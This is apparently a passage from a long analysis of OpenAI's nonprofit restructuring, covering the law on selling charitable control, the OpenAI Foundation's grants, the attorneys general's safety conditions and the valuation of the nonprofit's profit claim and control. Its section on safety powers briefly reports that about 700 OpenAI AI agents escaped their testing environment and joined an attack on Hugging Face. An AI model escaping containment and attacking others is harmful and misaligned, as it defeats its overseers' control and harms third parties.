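3. Control of a leading AGI developer serves that purpose in a way that grants cannot.
4. Therefore, no price would justify giving up control.

The claim about assets has strong legal support. "You can't just do that," Dorff told Engadget about the plan to give up control and the rights to AGI profits, because a nonprofit's assets must stay dedicated to its purpose. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, the Delaware case that the signatories relied on, the court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". But a charity can still sell an asset, such as a building, if it gets a fair price and spends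 the money on its purpose. Selling control is different only if the money can't advance that purpose as control does.

The signatories' reading of the purpose is also convincing. They quote Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

It is less clear whether grants could replace control. Wiblin argued in his interview with Chan Loui that a controlling nonprofit can insist on being present when OpenAI makes its most important decisions. He said that foundations trying to influence AI from outside struggle to give away more than a few billion dollars, because there are too few good projects and some of the work can only happen inside companies or governments. Chan Loui agreed that the nonprofit's importance came from its position inside the company. But Wiblin also said that large grants can achieve more than they could five years earlier,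 because some safety research now needs so much computing power.

The signatories compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. The comparison makes the objection clear but overstates OpenAI's lead. No other atomic bomb programme was close to the Manhattan Project, whereas OpenAI had several strong competitors that could have carried on if its nonprofit had ordered a delay.

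Dorff told Obsolete that he could not see any amount of money that would let the nonprofit pursue its mission better. Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because grants might serve the mission better in some other way even if they can't do what control does. Wiblin guessed that control gave the nonprofit perhaps a 20% chance of directing the major decisions about AGI, provided that it hired staff and insisted on taking part. If its board had only a 10% chance of doing so, the overall chance would fall to 2%, and tens of billions of dollars in grants might achieve more.

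Even a weaker version of the objection is a serious problem for OpenAI. The directors had to believe that the money would serve the nonprofit's purpose better than control did, and OpenAI had not publicly explained why it would. The signatories asked the attorneys general to find out what analysis the board had done and what alternatives it had considered. The monetary value of control is a separate question that arises only if the nonprofit may sell that control.

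### When a charity may change its purpose

A charity that wants to use its existing assets for a new purpose usually needs a court's permission. Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, a law professor at UCLA, set out the rules in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025). The doctrine is called cy pres, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible", and it works in two steps:

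1. The court decides whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. The state attorney general takes part in the case.
2. If it has, the court may approve a new purpose, but only one as close as possible to the old one.

For example, a charity founded to treat a disease that no longer exists might get permission to treat a similar disease, but could not expect permission to open an art museum.

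OpenAI's purpose was lawful, and nobody had shown it to be impossible. A purpose is wasteful when a charity has more money than the purpose requires, and OpenAI was arguing that it had too little. The remaining ground for changing the purpose was impracticability, which Chan Loui and Horwitz describe as ill-defined and rarely applied. OpenAI could have argued that it was impracticable to fund AGI while the nonprofit stayed in control. Chan Loui answered in ProMarket that the purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, not to develop it first, so OpenAI could still pursue it at a slower pace.

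However, she understood OpenAI to be saying that it was changing only its activities. A charity that relieves hunger can close its soup kitchen and fund food banks without changing its purpose. If OpenAI was doing something similar, the cy pres test would not apply. The question would then be whether the directors had met their duty to advance the purpose, which was the main focus of the April 2025 letter.

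Chan Loui accepted that OpenAI's position would be plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but thought this charity's purpose was tied to its control of the company. That link is open to dispute, because the passages she quotes from the nonprofit's certificate do not mention controlling a company, and they name "conducting and/or funding" AI research as ways to carry out the purpose.

She and Horwitz did not think the nonprofit had to remain the parent company forever. They would have accepted a separation if it met three conditions:

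- The nonprofit receives fair market value for everything it gives up, including control, and has enough cash to operate.
- More than half of its directors have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners.
- Its new work includes monitoring, evaluating and reporting on AI companies, including OpenAI.

In December 2024, OpenAI promised a fair valuation but did not mention payment for control or make any commitment on the other two conditions. No court ruled on the change of purpose, because OpenAI revised the plan first.

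### Whether health care, education and science fall within the purpose

The certificate allows the nonprofit to do more than the short version of its mission suggests. According to the text in ProMarket, it may support efforts to safely develop and distribute AGI "and its associated benefits". It may also support related educational, economic and safety policy initiatives.

Whether a project qualifies therefore depends on its connection to AI. A programme that gives rural nurses an AI diagnostic tool would help distribute the technology's benefits. A new hospital wing or an ordinary scholarship fund would do good but would be hard to connect to the purpose.

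OpenAI listed "health care, education, and science" as causes for the nonprofit in its post, without mentioning AI among them. Chan Loui and Horwitz concluded that these causes had little to do with making sure AGI benefits humanity. Former OpenAI researchers Jan Leike and Miles Brundage had raised similar objections soon after the announcement. This is a fair criticism of what OpenAI published, although the list could also have described a programme built around AI.

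Even such a programme would have served only part of the nonprofit's purpose. Spreading the benefits of AGI does little good if the technology goes badly wrong, and none of the three causes OpenAI named was aimed at preventing that. The programme could therefore have been a legitimate use of the nonprofit's money but a poor substitute for control of the company.

### Whether the nonprofit still had control to give up

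Some of OpenAI's critics thought the nonprofit had already lost control in practice. Public Citizen told the attorneys general that since at least November 2023 the nonprofit had been "little more than a rubber stamp". Public Citizen wanted them to dissolve the nonprofit and use the value of its assets for charity. Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, still called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in October 2025. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company.

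Chan Loui took a similar view in late 2024. She told Transformer that the nonprofit might already have lost control, given that the restructuring was going ahead, and that perhaps the best it could hope for was to "take the money and run". She said there was too much outside investment to sustain the old model.

The following April she called the nonprofit's position "priceless". The two statements are compatible, because control of OpenAI could be extremely valuable but would be worth very little to a board unwilling to use it. She believed the nonprofit would be abandoning its original purpose, but she also thought a well-funded foundation could "do a lot of good". With tens of billions of dollars, the foundation could have paid for far more research and health care than the nonprofit had ever supported.

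However, the investors wrote the removal of the nonprofit's control into the terms of their funding, which suggests that it still had some control and that they apparently thought a future board might use it. Executives may also behave more carefully when they know a board can overrule them, even if it rarely does.

Chan Loui thought that the directors who had tried to protect the nonprofit's purpose had left, and that those who remained were friendly to Altman. A board that weak might also negotiate badly for the nonprofit if it took the money, and might not run an independent foundation afterwards.

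The April 2025 letter proposed strengthening the board instead. It called for the board to have a majority of directors with no personal interest in the for-profit, more expertise, a staff and budget, and prompt answers from management. It also called for the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the restructuring decision. These measures would have addressed the weakness directly, but they depended on the attorneys general's willingness to confront one of the most valuable private companies in the world. Horwitz had warned Transformer that "the law has a way of getting weak" with $150 billion at stake.

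### What the Foundation has given since

When OpenAI completed its recapitalization in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience, which means helping society cope with the risks of AI. The commitment had no time frame, according to Fortune (2026). Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, gave a nearer target of at least $1 billion over the following year for life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes.

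The Foundation has announced these grants, among others:

| Announced | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 community organisations |
| 2026 | $9.5 million | Organisations using AI in areas such as health |
| September 2026 | More than $125 million | Universities and nonprofits that create or preserve scientific datasets |
| October 2026 | $50 million | 163 community nonprofits |

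The figures for the community grants come from the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* and *Supporting Communities* (2026). Mahajan and Trefethen describe the scientific grants in *Public Data for Health* (2026). They expect many medical breakthroughs to come from combining AI models with new data, and say that no single institution may have enough incentive to pay for that data.

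By early December 2026, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese account of a *New York Times* report. The Foundation had therefore met Taylor's target early if approved commitments count, but had not yet met it if only payments count.

These sums are small beside the Foundation's wealth. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026), making it the largest US charity, according to a *Times* report quoted by Slashdot (*OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026). The Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. Even $1 billion a year would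 be 0.6% of its holdings, and at that rate it would need 25 years to spend the $25 billion.

Not for Private Gain compared this with the 5% a year that private foundations must pay out, which would come to more than $8 billion. It called the slow pace surprising because Altman had said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

The Foundation has some excuse, since it received its shares only in October 2025, hired its first full-time staff the following March, and holds most of its wealth in a company that is not yet publicly traded. Wiblin had warned in 2024 that a nonprofit paid only in shares might have little to spend while it could still influence AGI. The December 2024 plan would also have paid the nonprofit in shares, and OpenAI had not said how or when the nonprofit could turn them into cash.

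The Foundation's programmes fit the charitable purpose better than the list in the December 2024 post did. Education is no longer one of the main headings, and the AI resilience programme covers children's safety, protection against biological threats, and independent testing of AI models. Not for Private Gain, which criticises OpenAI on most other points, judged the grant areas aligned with the mission.

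The Foundation has done all this while keeping the power to appoint the company's board, which is strong evidence that the nonprofit did not have to give up control to become a major funder. But OpenAI may have been partly right that overseeing the company and funding charity are hard to do well together. Not for Private Gain found that the Foundation had hired people for grants and general operations, but found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. At the 2026 trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

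### The safety powers the attorneys general secured

Neither attorney general accepted charitable funding as a replacement for control. Kathy Jennings of Delaware said her review had focused on the priority of the safety mission, the nonprofit's control over the PBC, and fair treatment of the nonprofit. Rob Bonta of California said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025) that his office had won concessions to ensure "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose".

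OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) lists the conditions, which include these:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. It must also approve any change to the PBC's mission and any sale of the company.
- On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety and security actions, and can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the PBC's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.
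- The PBC must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its research, models and employees without charge. If they disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides.
- The PBC must publish the Charter and report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Its senior staff must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

The nonprofit thus kept the power to direct the business only on safety and security. It also kept the power to appoint directors, although Not For Private Gain notes that shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. Beyond these powers, it no longer has a right to govern AGI. The attorneys general can still hold the nonprofit to its purpose when it uses its remaining powers, and they can enforce the new agreements.

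The Charter's promise to stop and assist also survived in a weaker form. The PBC adopted the Charter as its principles, but Not For Private Gain points out that the promise does not legally bind the company because it is not in the company's certificate.

OpenAI offered none of these powers in its December 2024 post. The safety committee already existed, and the nonprofit's board had set out its authority in September 2024, but OpenAI did not say what would happen to the committee once the PBC ran the business.

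The committee has since used its authority. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said the company had not resisted. His testimony is some of the best evidence that control can do things grants can't, since a foundation with no authority over OpenAI could not have required it to wait. It also counts against Weissman's claim that the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company, though Kolter did not explain why the committee wanted the delays.

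In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment in which OpenAI was testing them and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not for Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible. It is not publicly known whether the safety committee had heard about earlier containment failures. The committee has a legal right to halt a release, but its members are part-time directors, and that right is of limited use if they learn about a danger too late.

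The nonprofit could still give up control. Its power over the PBC's board comes from a special class of shares, and the California agreement does not stop the nonprofit's directors from giving up those shares. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, so a future attorney general may have to decide whether a charity can sell that control.

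## What the nonprofit's shares should have been worth

Even if the law let the nonprofit give up control of OpenAI, which many critics denied, it still had to receive fair value in return. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* explains that without a fair-value rule, people could strip a charity of its assets for their own benefit. According to Transformer, anyone who buys such assets for private gain has to pay full market value. This usually means the price that a well-informed buyer and seller would agree on if neither had to trade.

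Delaware also looks at how the parties reach the price. According to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*, Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, told the court in December 2024 that she would check whether the deal met Delaware's "entire fairness" test. When the people approving a deal have a conflict of interest, this test requires them to show that they bargained fairly and that the price was fair.

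In May 2025, after agreeing to leave the nonprofit in control, OpenAI wrote that the restructuring was "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler". But the nonprofit was still exchanging one set of rights for another, and it could lose a great deal if the new rights were worth less. OpenAI had accepted this in December 2024, when it promised a fair valuation.

Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have exchanged three things for shares: a small capped stake in the profits, the claim on everything above the caps, and control of the company. The nonprofit's accounts gave almost no indication of what these were worth. *2024 IRS990 OpenAI*, the OpenAI Foundation's tax return, lists about $14 million at the end of the year, when investors valued the for-profit at $157 billion.

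OpenAI could have avoided valuing the residual claim by leaving it in place. In the Bloomberg column *Who Owns OpenAI?*, Levine (2024) pointed out that a company can change its legal form and keep an unusual way of dividing profits. But anyone buying new shares would then have to estimate how much might go to holders of the old claims before deciding what a share was worth. Levine thought it would be easier to value the old claims once and convert them into stock.

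### Whom the advisers would work for

OpenAI said that "independent financial advisors" would determine the valuation, but it did not say who would hire them. An advisor can be independent of OpenAI's managers and investors without working for the nonprofit, and checking whether a price is reasonable is a different job from trying to get a client the highest price.

By October 2024 OpenAI had hired Goldman Sachs, and Microsoft had hired Morgan Stanley, to advise on how much of the new company Microsoft should own. Levine expected Morgan Stanley to predict modest profits, because Microsoft was entitled to about 75% of the early ones. He expected Goldman to predict enormous profits, because Microsoft would then reach the cap on its profits and end up with a small percentage of the total.

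Goldman's argument would also have helped the nonprofit, since profits far above the caps would belong to it. But a high forecast would have reduced the shares of OpenAI's employees and other capped investors too. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui said she understood Goldman to be representing OpenAI as a whole, mainly against Microsoft. She said the nonprofit had its own lawyers and thought they were good. She did not know of any valuation experts working only for the nonprofit, but said it might have hired some without announcing it.

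The nonprofit's directors also controlled the for-profit, so the same people would decide how much the company offered and how much the charity accepted. In most sales, one board tries to raise the price and another tries to lower it. Garrison Lovely noted in Obsolete that every dollar of stock given to the nonprofit was a dollar OpenAI could not offer to future investors. A director who wanted the company to raise as much money as possible therefore had a reason to accept less for the charity, even with no personal stake.

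The attorneys general supplied some of the missing scrutiny. The Delaware Department of Justice says that Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis as her own financial adviser for the review she opened on 9 October 2024. 80,000 Hours reports that both attorneys general used independent advisers to check that the final deal was fair to the nonprofit. But Jennings did not disclose Moelis's valuation when she announced the result, so outsiders cannot tell what Moelis assumed about OpenAI's future profits.

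### The figures reported at the time

OpenAI never announced a price for the December 2024 plan. Press reports, Musk's bid and the eventual result give these figures:

| Date | Value for the nonprofit | As a share of OpenAI's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | About $37.5 billion | 24% of $157 billion |
| January 2025 | About $30 billion | 19% of $157 billion, or 9% of a reported $340 billion |
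| February 2025 | $97.4 billion, offered by Musk's group | 62% of $157 billion, or 29% of $340 billion |
| October 2025 | About $130 billion, plus a warrant | 26% of about $500 billion |

The October 2024 figure comes from a report in The Information that the nonprofit would receive at least 25% of the company. A quarter of $150 billion is $37.5 billion, so the calculation probably used OpenAI's value before the new $6.6 billion investment.

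In late January, the *Financial Times* reported that the nonprofit might get only about $30 billion and that OpenAI had not settled the final price. Not For Private Gain calculated two percentages for the table because OpenAI was then trying to raise money at more than twice its October valuation. If the nonprofit had kept a 24% share at $340 billion, its stake would have been worth about $82 billion. The reported price fell by a fifth while the company's value was rising. The two newspapers may have had different sources, and the lower figure may have used the old valuation, but $30 billion doesn't look generous in either case.

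The nonprofit reported in its tax filings that it had no "controlled entities", a term with a specific meaning in tax law. Chan Loui inferred from this that it was probably entitled to no more than half of the company's future profits. Transformer described half of $157 billion, or $78.5 billion, as a ceiling if the nonprofit's share of profits alone determined its price. In his interview with Chan Loui, Rob Wiblin said he had heard that about $80 billion might be fairer than $37.5 billion.

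These estimates are far apart, and the valuation experts Transformer consulted could not say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. One reason is that the residual claim is unusually hard to value.

### The residual claim against a 24% shareholding

To compare the residual claim with ordinary shares, one needs to know how much the for-profit would have to pay out before the claim was worth anything. Levine estimated about $272 billion from a *Wall Street Journal* account of how OpenAI would divide its profits:

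- Early investors would get the first $194 million.
- Microsoft would get 75% of the next $17.3 billion, with the rest going to early investors and employees.
- After that, Microsoft would get 49%, employees 41%, other investors 8% and the nonprofit 2%, until Microsoft reached its cap.
- The nonprofit would get everything above that.

Levine did not know Microsoft's cap, so he assumed it was ten times its $13.75 billion investment, or $137.5 billion. Microsoft would have received about $13 billion from the first $17.5 billion of profit and would need another $124.5 billion to reach the cap. Since Microsoft would get 49% of each further dollar, that would take about $254 billion more profit, for a total of about $272 billion.

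So $272 billion was an illustration based on one investor's assumed cap, not a total of everyone's caps. It was surprisingly close to the $275 billion figure David Schizer gave at the 2026 trial. Microsoft's cap seems to have been lower than Levine assumed, since its 2023 documents put it at $92 billion. That fits with *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that cites Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was down to "single digits".

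Let *D* be the total that OpenAI ever pays out and *K* the amount it must pay before the residual claim starts. The claim is then worth *D* − *K*, or nothing if *D* is less than *K*. A 24% shareholding is worth 0.24 × *D*. The two are equal when

*D* − *K* = 0.24 × *D*, or *D* = *K* / 0.76.

If *K* is $272 billion, this happens at about $358 billion. The calculation doesn't account for when the money arrives or for the nonprofit's 2% share below the caps, which would add at most about $5 billion.

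| Total paid out | 24% shareholding | Residual claim, caps fixed | Residual claim, caps after ten years of 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $157 billion | $38 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $358 billion | $86 billion | $86 billion | nothing |
| $1 trillion | $240 billion | $728 billion | nothing |
| $5 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion |

If OpenAI paid out exactly what investors thought it was worth in October 2024, the nonprofit would get much more from shares than from its old rights, which would pay only about $2.8 billion, all from the 2% share. Someone who expected that outcome could reasonably call $37.5 billion a generous offer. But if the caps were fixed and OpenAI paid out $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would lose $488 billion by taking the shares.

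The last column of the table uses the reported 20% annual increase in the caps. After ten increases, *K* would be $272 billion × 1.2¹⁰, or about $1.68 trillion. The residual claim would then be worth nothing if total payouts were $1 trillion, and the nonprofit would prefer a 24% shareholding unless they passed about $2.2 trillion.

The figures also show a problem with Chan Loui's ceiling, because the nonprofit's percentage of profits grew as profits rose. With fixed caps, it would receive more than half of the total once payouts exceeded about $544 billion. The tax filing may have described the nonprofit's share of the profits OpenAI could expect in the near future, but it could not have described its share in every possible outcome.

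The newest investors' profits may not have been capped. Levine (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* that every investor's share of the profits had been capped "until recently". He had earlier guessed that the $750 million Microsoft put into the October 2024 round was closer to ordinary stock. If some investors had no cap, they would have shared the largest profits with the nonprofit, and its claim would have been worth less than in the table.

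### Why the odds of extreme success mattered

The residual claim works like a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price. An option to buy a share for $100 is worth $50 at expiration if the share is then worth $150, and nothing if the share is worth $80. The nonprofit did not have to pay anything to collect on its claim, but the claim has the same pattern of returns, with *K* in place of the fixed price.

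An option can be valuable even when the underlying asset will probably end up worth less than the fixed price, because the holder benefits from very good outcomes and loses nothing more in very bad ones. Its value therefore depends on how likely the very good outcomes are, which we can't infer from OpenAI's valuation alone.

Suppose three forecasters agree that OpenAI's payouts will average $157 billion, but disagree about the odds. All three would put the same value on a 24% shareholding. They would value the residual claim very differently:

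| Forecast | 24% shareholding | Residual claim, caps fixed | Residual claim, caps after ten years of 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $157 billion for certain | $38 billion | nothing | nothing |
| 10% chance of $1.57 trillion, otherwise nothing | $38 billion | $130 billion | nothing |
| 1% chance of $15.7 trillion, otherwise nothing | $38 billion | $154 billion | $140 billion |

In the second forecast, for example, the claim with fixed caps pays $1.57 trillion minus $272 billion, or about $1.3 trillion, one time in ten, so it is worth $130 billion on average. A real valuation would use many more outcomes and discount money that arrives later, but investors who agreed on OpenAI's price could still disagree by more than $100 billion about the value of the nonprofit's claim.

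OpenAI's public statements implied that the nonprofit's residual claim was worth a lot. The company had said that success would create far more wealth than it owed to investors, and had warned them that money might mean something different after AGI. If its leaders believed this, 24% of the shares was probably too little for the claim, unless rising caps on investors' returns had already taken away most of its value. The 2019 promise to share AGI's profits with the world had never been worth much if they didn't believe it.

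The rising caps matter most in the middle forecast, where OpenAI becomes one of the world's most valuable companies but not an unprecedented one. Ten years of increases reduce the nonprofit's claim in that forecast from $130 billion to nothing. Much of the nonprofit's potential loss may therefore have come from the agreement to raise the caps, which was made well before December 2024.

### Whether control needed its own price

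Even a perfect valuation of the residual claim would not settle what the nonprofit should get for control, and Transformer found that experts disagreed about this. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at the investment firm Hangar Management, said the law did not require a separate payment for control on top of the nonprofit's share of the company's value. She thought the nonprofit should benefit from the change of control, but could not tell from the reports whether it would. Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz thought the law required payment for everything of value the nonprofit lost, including control and the company's commitment to the charitable purpose.

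Astral Codex Ten illustrates the disagreement with an example in which OpenAI is worth $30 billion under nonprofit control and would be worth $100 billion without it. A new company offers the nonprofit 40% of its shares in exchange for OpenAI. Once the deal closes, those shares are worth $40 billion, so the nonprofit is $10 billion better off. The new company's other shareholders get the remaining $60 billion.

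Blackistone's position allows a deal like this because the nonprofit receives a share of a more valuable company in return for giving up control. Chan Loui and Horwitz's position implies that the board should also ask why the nonprofit would get only $10 billion of the $70 billion in new value, when the deal creates that value only because the nonprofit agrees to give up control. Wiblin similarly asked whether the nonprofit was owed OpenAI's value with or without nonprofit control, and he thought it was owed the second, which was higher.

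Investors acted as though the nonprofit's control was worth something. Those who invested in October 2024 had the right to a refund with 9% interest if OpenAI did not restructure. Michael Labriola, a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, told Transformer that removing the charity's control would significantly increase OpenAI's value to investors.

Buyers of ordinary companies often pay a control premium, an extra amount for the power to run the company. Obsolete gives a typical range of 20% to 30%, with some premiums as high as 70%. Lovely applied premiums of 20% to 70% to a $300 billion valuation and got $60 billion to $210 billion for the nonprofit's control. On the older valuation of $157 billion, a 20% premium would be about $31 billion, more than the nonprofit's entire reported stake in January 2025.

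These estimates are probably too simple. Investors had agreed to the $157 billion valuation on the condition that OpenAI would end nonprofit control, so the valuation already included at least some of the benefit of ending it. Adding a premium could count the same gain twice. Premiums in ordinary takeovers also reflect what a buyer can earn by running the company differently, whereas this nonprofit held control to put its mission before profit. The comparison is good evidence that control is worth money, but it doesn't establish how much control of OpenAI was worth.

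A better method would be to estimate OpenAI's value with and without nonprofit control, then decide how to divide the difference. OpenAI has not published either estimate.

### Musk's $97.4 billion bid

In February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit and promised to match any higher bid. Nobody can buy a charity the way one buys a company, so Lovely took the offer to be for the nonprofit's assets, mainly control of the for-profit and the residual claim.

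Obsolete reports that Altman publicly declined and jokingly offered to buy Twitter, which Musk owned, for $9.74 billion, a tenth of the bid. Musk replied, "Swindler".

The offer was more than three times the $30 billion reported in January, which made a deal at that price harder to defend. The board had a duty to get fair value, and it would now have to explain to two attorneys general why the nonprofit should accept so much less. Lovely thought Musk made the bid to set a minimum price and so make the restructuring more expensive.

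The bid is weaker evidence of what the assets were worth. Musk owned a competing AI company and was suing OpenAI, so he could benefit from making the offer even if he never paid anything. He might also have valued control more than other buyers would, because it would let him direct a rival. He made the offer without a negotiation in which both sides could examine the contracts and test his ability to pay.

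The board could also reasonably have rejected a higher offer on charitable grounds, because a charity has to consider what a buyer will do with an asset central to its purpose. Astral Codex Ten suggests the directors could have argued that keeping Musk from controlling AGI was worth giving up $57 billion, the gap between his bid and a $40 billion deal. But this defence works only if control matters to the mission, so directors who relied on it would have to explain why the nonprofit should give control to the PBC's shareholders for even less money.

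The bid is therefore better evidence about the valuation process than about the right price. OpenAI had promised a fair valuation but had not invited competing bids, and Musk's offer was the only public test of its figures.

### What the nonprofit received in October 2025

Under the October 2025 recapitalization, the nonprofit received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, a contractual right to receive shares later if certain conditions are met. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the nonprofit will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares this means.

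Most of the increase over the $30 billion reported in January came from OpenAI's higher valuation. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the company's value rose from $157 billion to about $500 billion, a factor of 3.2. The nonprofit's share rose from 19% to 26%, a factor of about 1.4. At the October 2024 valuation, 26% would have been worth about $41 billion, only a little more than the $37.5 billion reported then.

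The 24% and 26% stakes are similar, but the two packages included very different rights. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have received its shares and lost control. In October 2025 it got slightly more of the company, the warrant, and the power to appoint the board. If the October 2024 report was accurate, OpenAI had been offering the nonprofit almost nothing extra for giving up control. Microsoft and the attorneys general also had to accept the later deal, which complicates the comparison, but it is hard to see why the nonprofit could keep control without accepting a smaller stake.

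The Foundation's control no longer depends on its 26% stake, either. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

The Foundation's holdings had reached $167 billion by the end of 2025, according to a tax filing that *The New York Times* described on 1 December 2026 in a report quoted by Slashdot. The filing lists $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares.

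If those rights are the warrant, the filing gives a rough idea of the warrant's value. If a 26% stake was worth $140.2 billion, the whole company would be worth about $539 billion, and the Foundation's package about 31% of that. This is an estimate, because the Foundation may have held slightly less than 26% by then and the filing may use different methods to value the two parts of the package.

### One of the best-resourced nonprofits in history

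In the December 2024 post, OpenAI promised that the plan would create "one of the best resourced non-profits in history". The October 2025 recapitalization fulfilled that promise, measured by total assets. The *Times* reported that the Foundation had more net assets than Harvard University, the hospitals affiliated with Kaiser Permanente, the Lilly Endowment or the Gates Foundation. The smaller stake under discussion in December might also have fulfilled it, since Wiblin thought even $40 billion would make the nonprofit one of the biggest charitable foundations.

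OpenAI could also easily keep its promise to multiply its donors' contributions. Even $30 billion is about 219 times the $137 million they gave in cash, and $130 billion is about 949 times that amount.

Whether the nonprofit got a fair price depends on how the value of its shares compares with the value of what it gave up for them, and neither comparison measures that. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit already owned the residual claim and controlled OpenAI. What it gave up could have been worth far more than its donors had contributed. A charity that exchanged assets worth $400 billion for shares worth $130 billion would become one of the richest in history and still lose $270 billion.

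Chan Loui compared being paid in shares that the nonprofit could not yet sell to being left money in a will and having to wait for the person to die. She hoped for a mixture of cash and shares, or a requirement that the company pay the nonprofit some cash every year. She also wanted some of the shares to have voting rights. OpenAI offered none of these terms in the December post.

### The charge of a vast undervaluation

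After the October 2025 recapitalization, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had lost more than $250 billion, and plausibly more than $500 billion, even if its new powers over the company were as strong as the old ones. He thought the December 2024 plan was worse, calling it "an all but total expropriation".

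His argument depends on the possibility of extreme success. He used Levine's figure of $272 billion for the caps, although he thought it was too low, and pointed out that OpenAI was reportedly considering a stock market listing at $1 trillion. He argued that most of OpenAI's expected profits would come from futures where it made more than $1 trillion, so the nonprofit would have been entitled to most of those expected profits.

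Mowshowitz left the full calculation to others, but his figures imply that the nonprofit had originally been entitled to about 76% of OpenAI. If it received $130 billion and lost another $250 billion, its original share was worth $380 billion, or 76% of a $500 billion company. A $500 billion loss would be impossible at that valuation, but at $1 trillion, where the nonprofit's 26% stake is worth $260 billion, a loss of that size also implies an original share of about 76%.

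Shortly before the deal closed, he had made a more modest claim, that a fair exchange would have given the nonprofit more than half of the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. If exactly half was fair, the nonprofit's loss at a $500 billion valuation would be $120 billion, less than half of his later minimum.

Mowshowitz was more persuasive about the existing investors. OpenAI might have needed to sell uncapped shares to new investors, but that didn't mean it had to remove the caps on money it had already raised. He doubted that people who had invested when OpenAI was worth less than $200 billion would demand refunds once it was worth $500 billion. Removing their caps gave them a share of profits that had belonged to the nonprofit.

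Microsoft is the clearest example. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft and OpenAI Finally Finalize Their Terms of Divorce* puts its new stake at 27%, worth about $135 billion. Even after one 20% increase, its cap would have been about $110 billion, before any adjustment for inflation. Microsoft received shares worth more than its cap probably allowed at the time, with no limit on future gains. The difference was not simply a gift, because Microsoft also agreed to change other terms of its partnership with OpenAI, and its cap would have kept rising.

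OpenAI responds that the Foundation will still benefit if the company becomes extremely valuable. It says that all shareholders now own the same kind of stock, which gains value as the company grows, and that the warrant makes the Foundation "the single largest long-term beneficiary" of the company's success. Microsoft's 27% was slightly larger than the Foundation's 26%, so this claim depends on the warrant. OpenAI adds that the Foundation's board, which approved the terms unanimously, had independent financial advisers. The vote is weak evidence of a fair price, because nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

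OpenAI has a better defence in the rising caps. If *K* began at $272 billion and grew by 20% a year, it would reach about $4.2 trillion after 15 years. The warrant has a similar threshold of $5 trillion, a tenfold rise from $500 billion, ignoring any new shares. OpenAI may have designed the warrant to replace the part of the residual claim that the nonprofit could still expect to collect.

On those assumptions, the Foundation's 26% would pay it more than the old claim unless total payouts exceeded about $5.7 trillion. If payouts reached $10 trillion, the old claim would pay $5.8 trillion and the 26% stake $2.6 trillion. To make up the $3.2 trillion difference, the warrant would have to more than double the Foundation's share of the company. The warrant is for "significant additional equity," which could mean that much or far less.

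Mowshowitz may therefore be right that the nonprofit lost a great deal, but his figures hold only if the caps rise slowly or the chance of multi-trillion-dollar profits is high. The exchange may instead have been fair, as OpenAI claims, but the company's best argument for this relies on cap increases that, according to the forum post on the caps, it had not publicly acknowledged.

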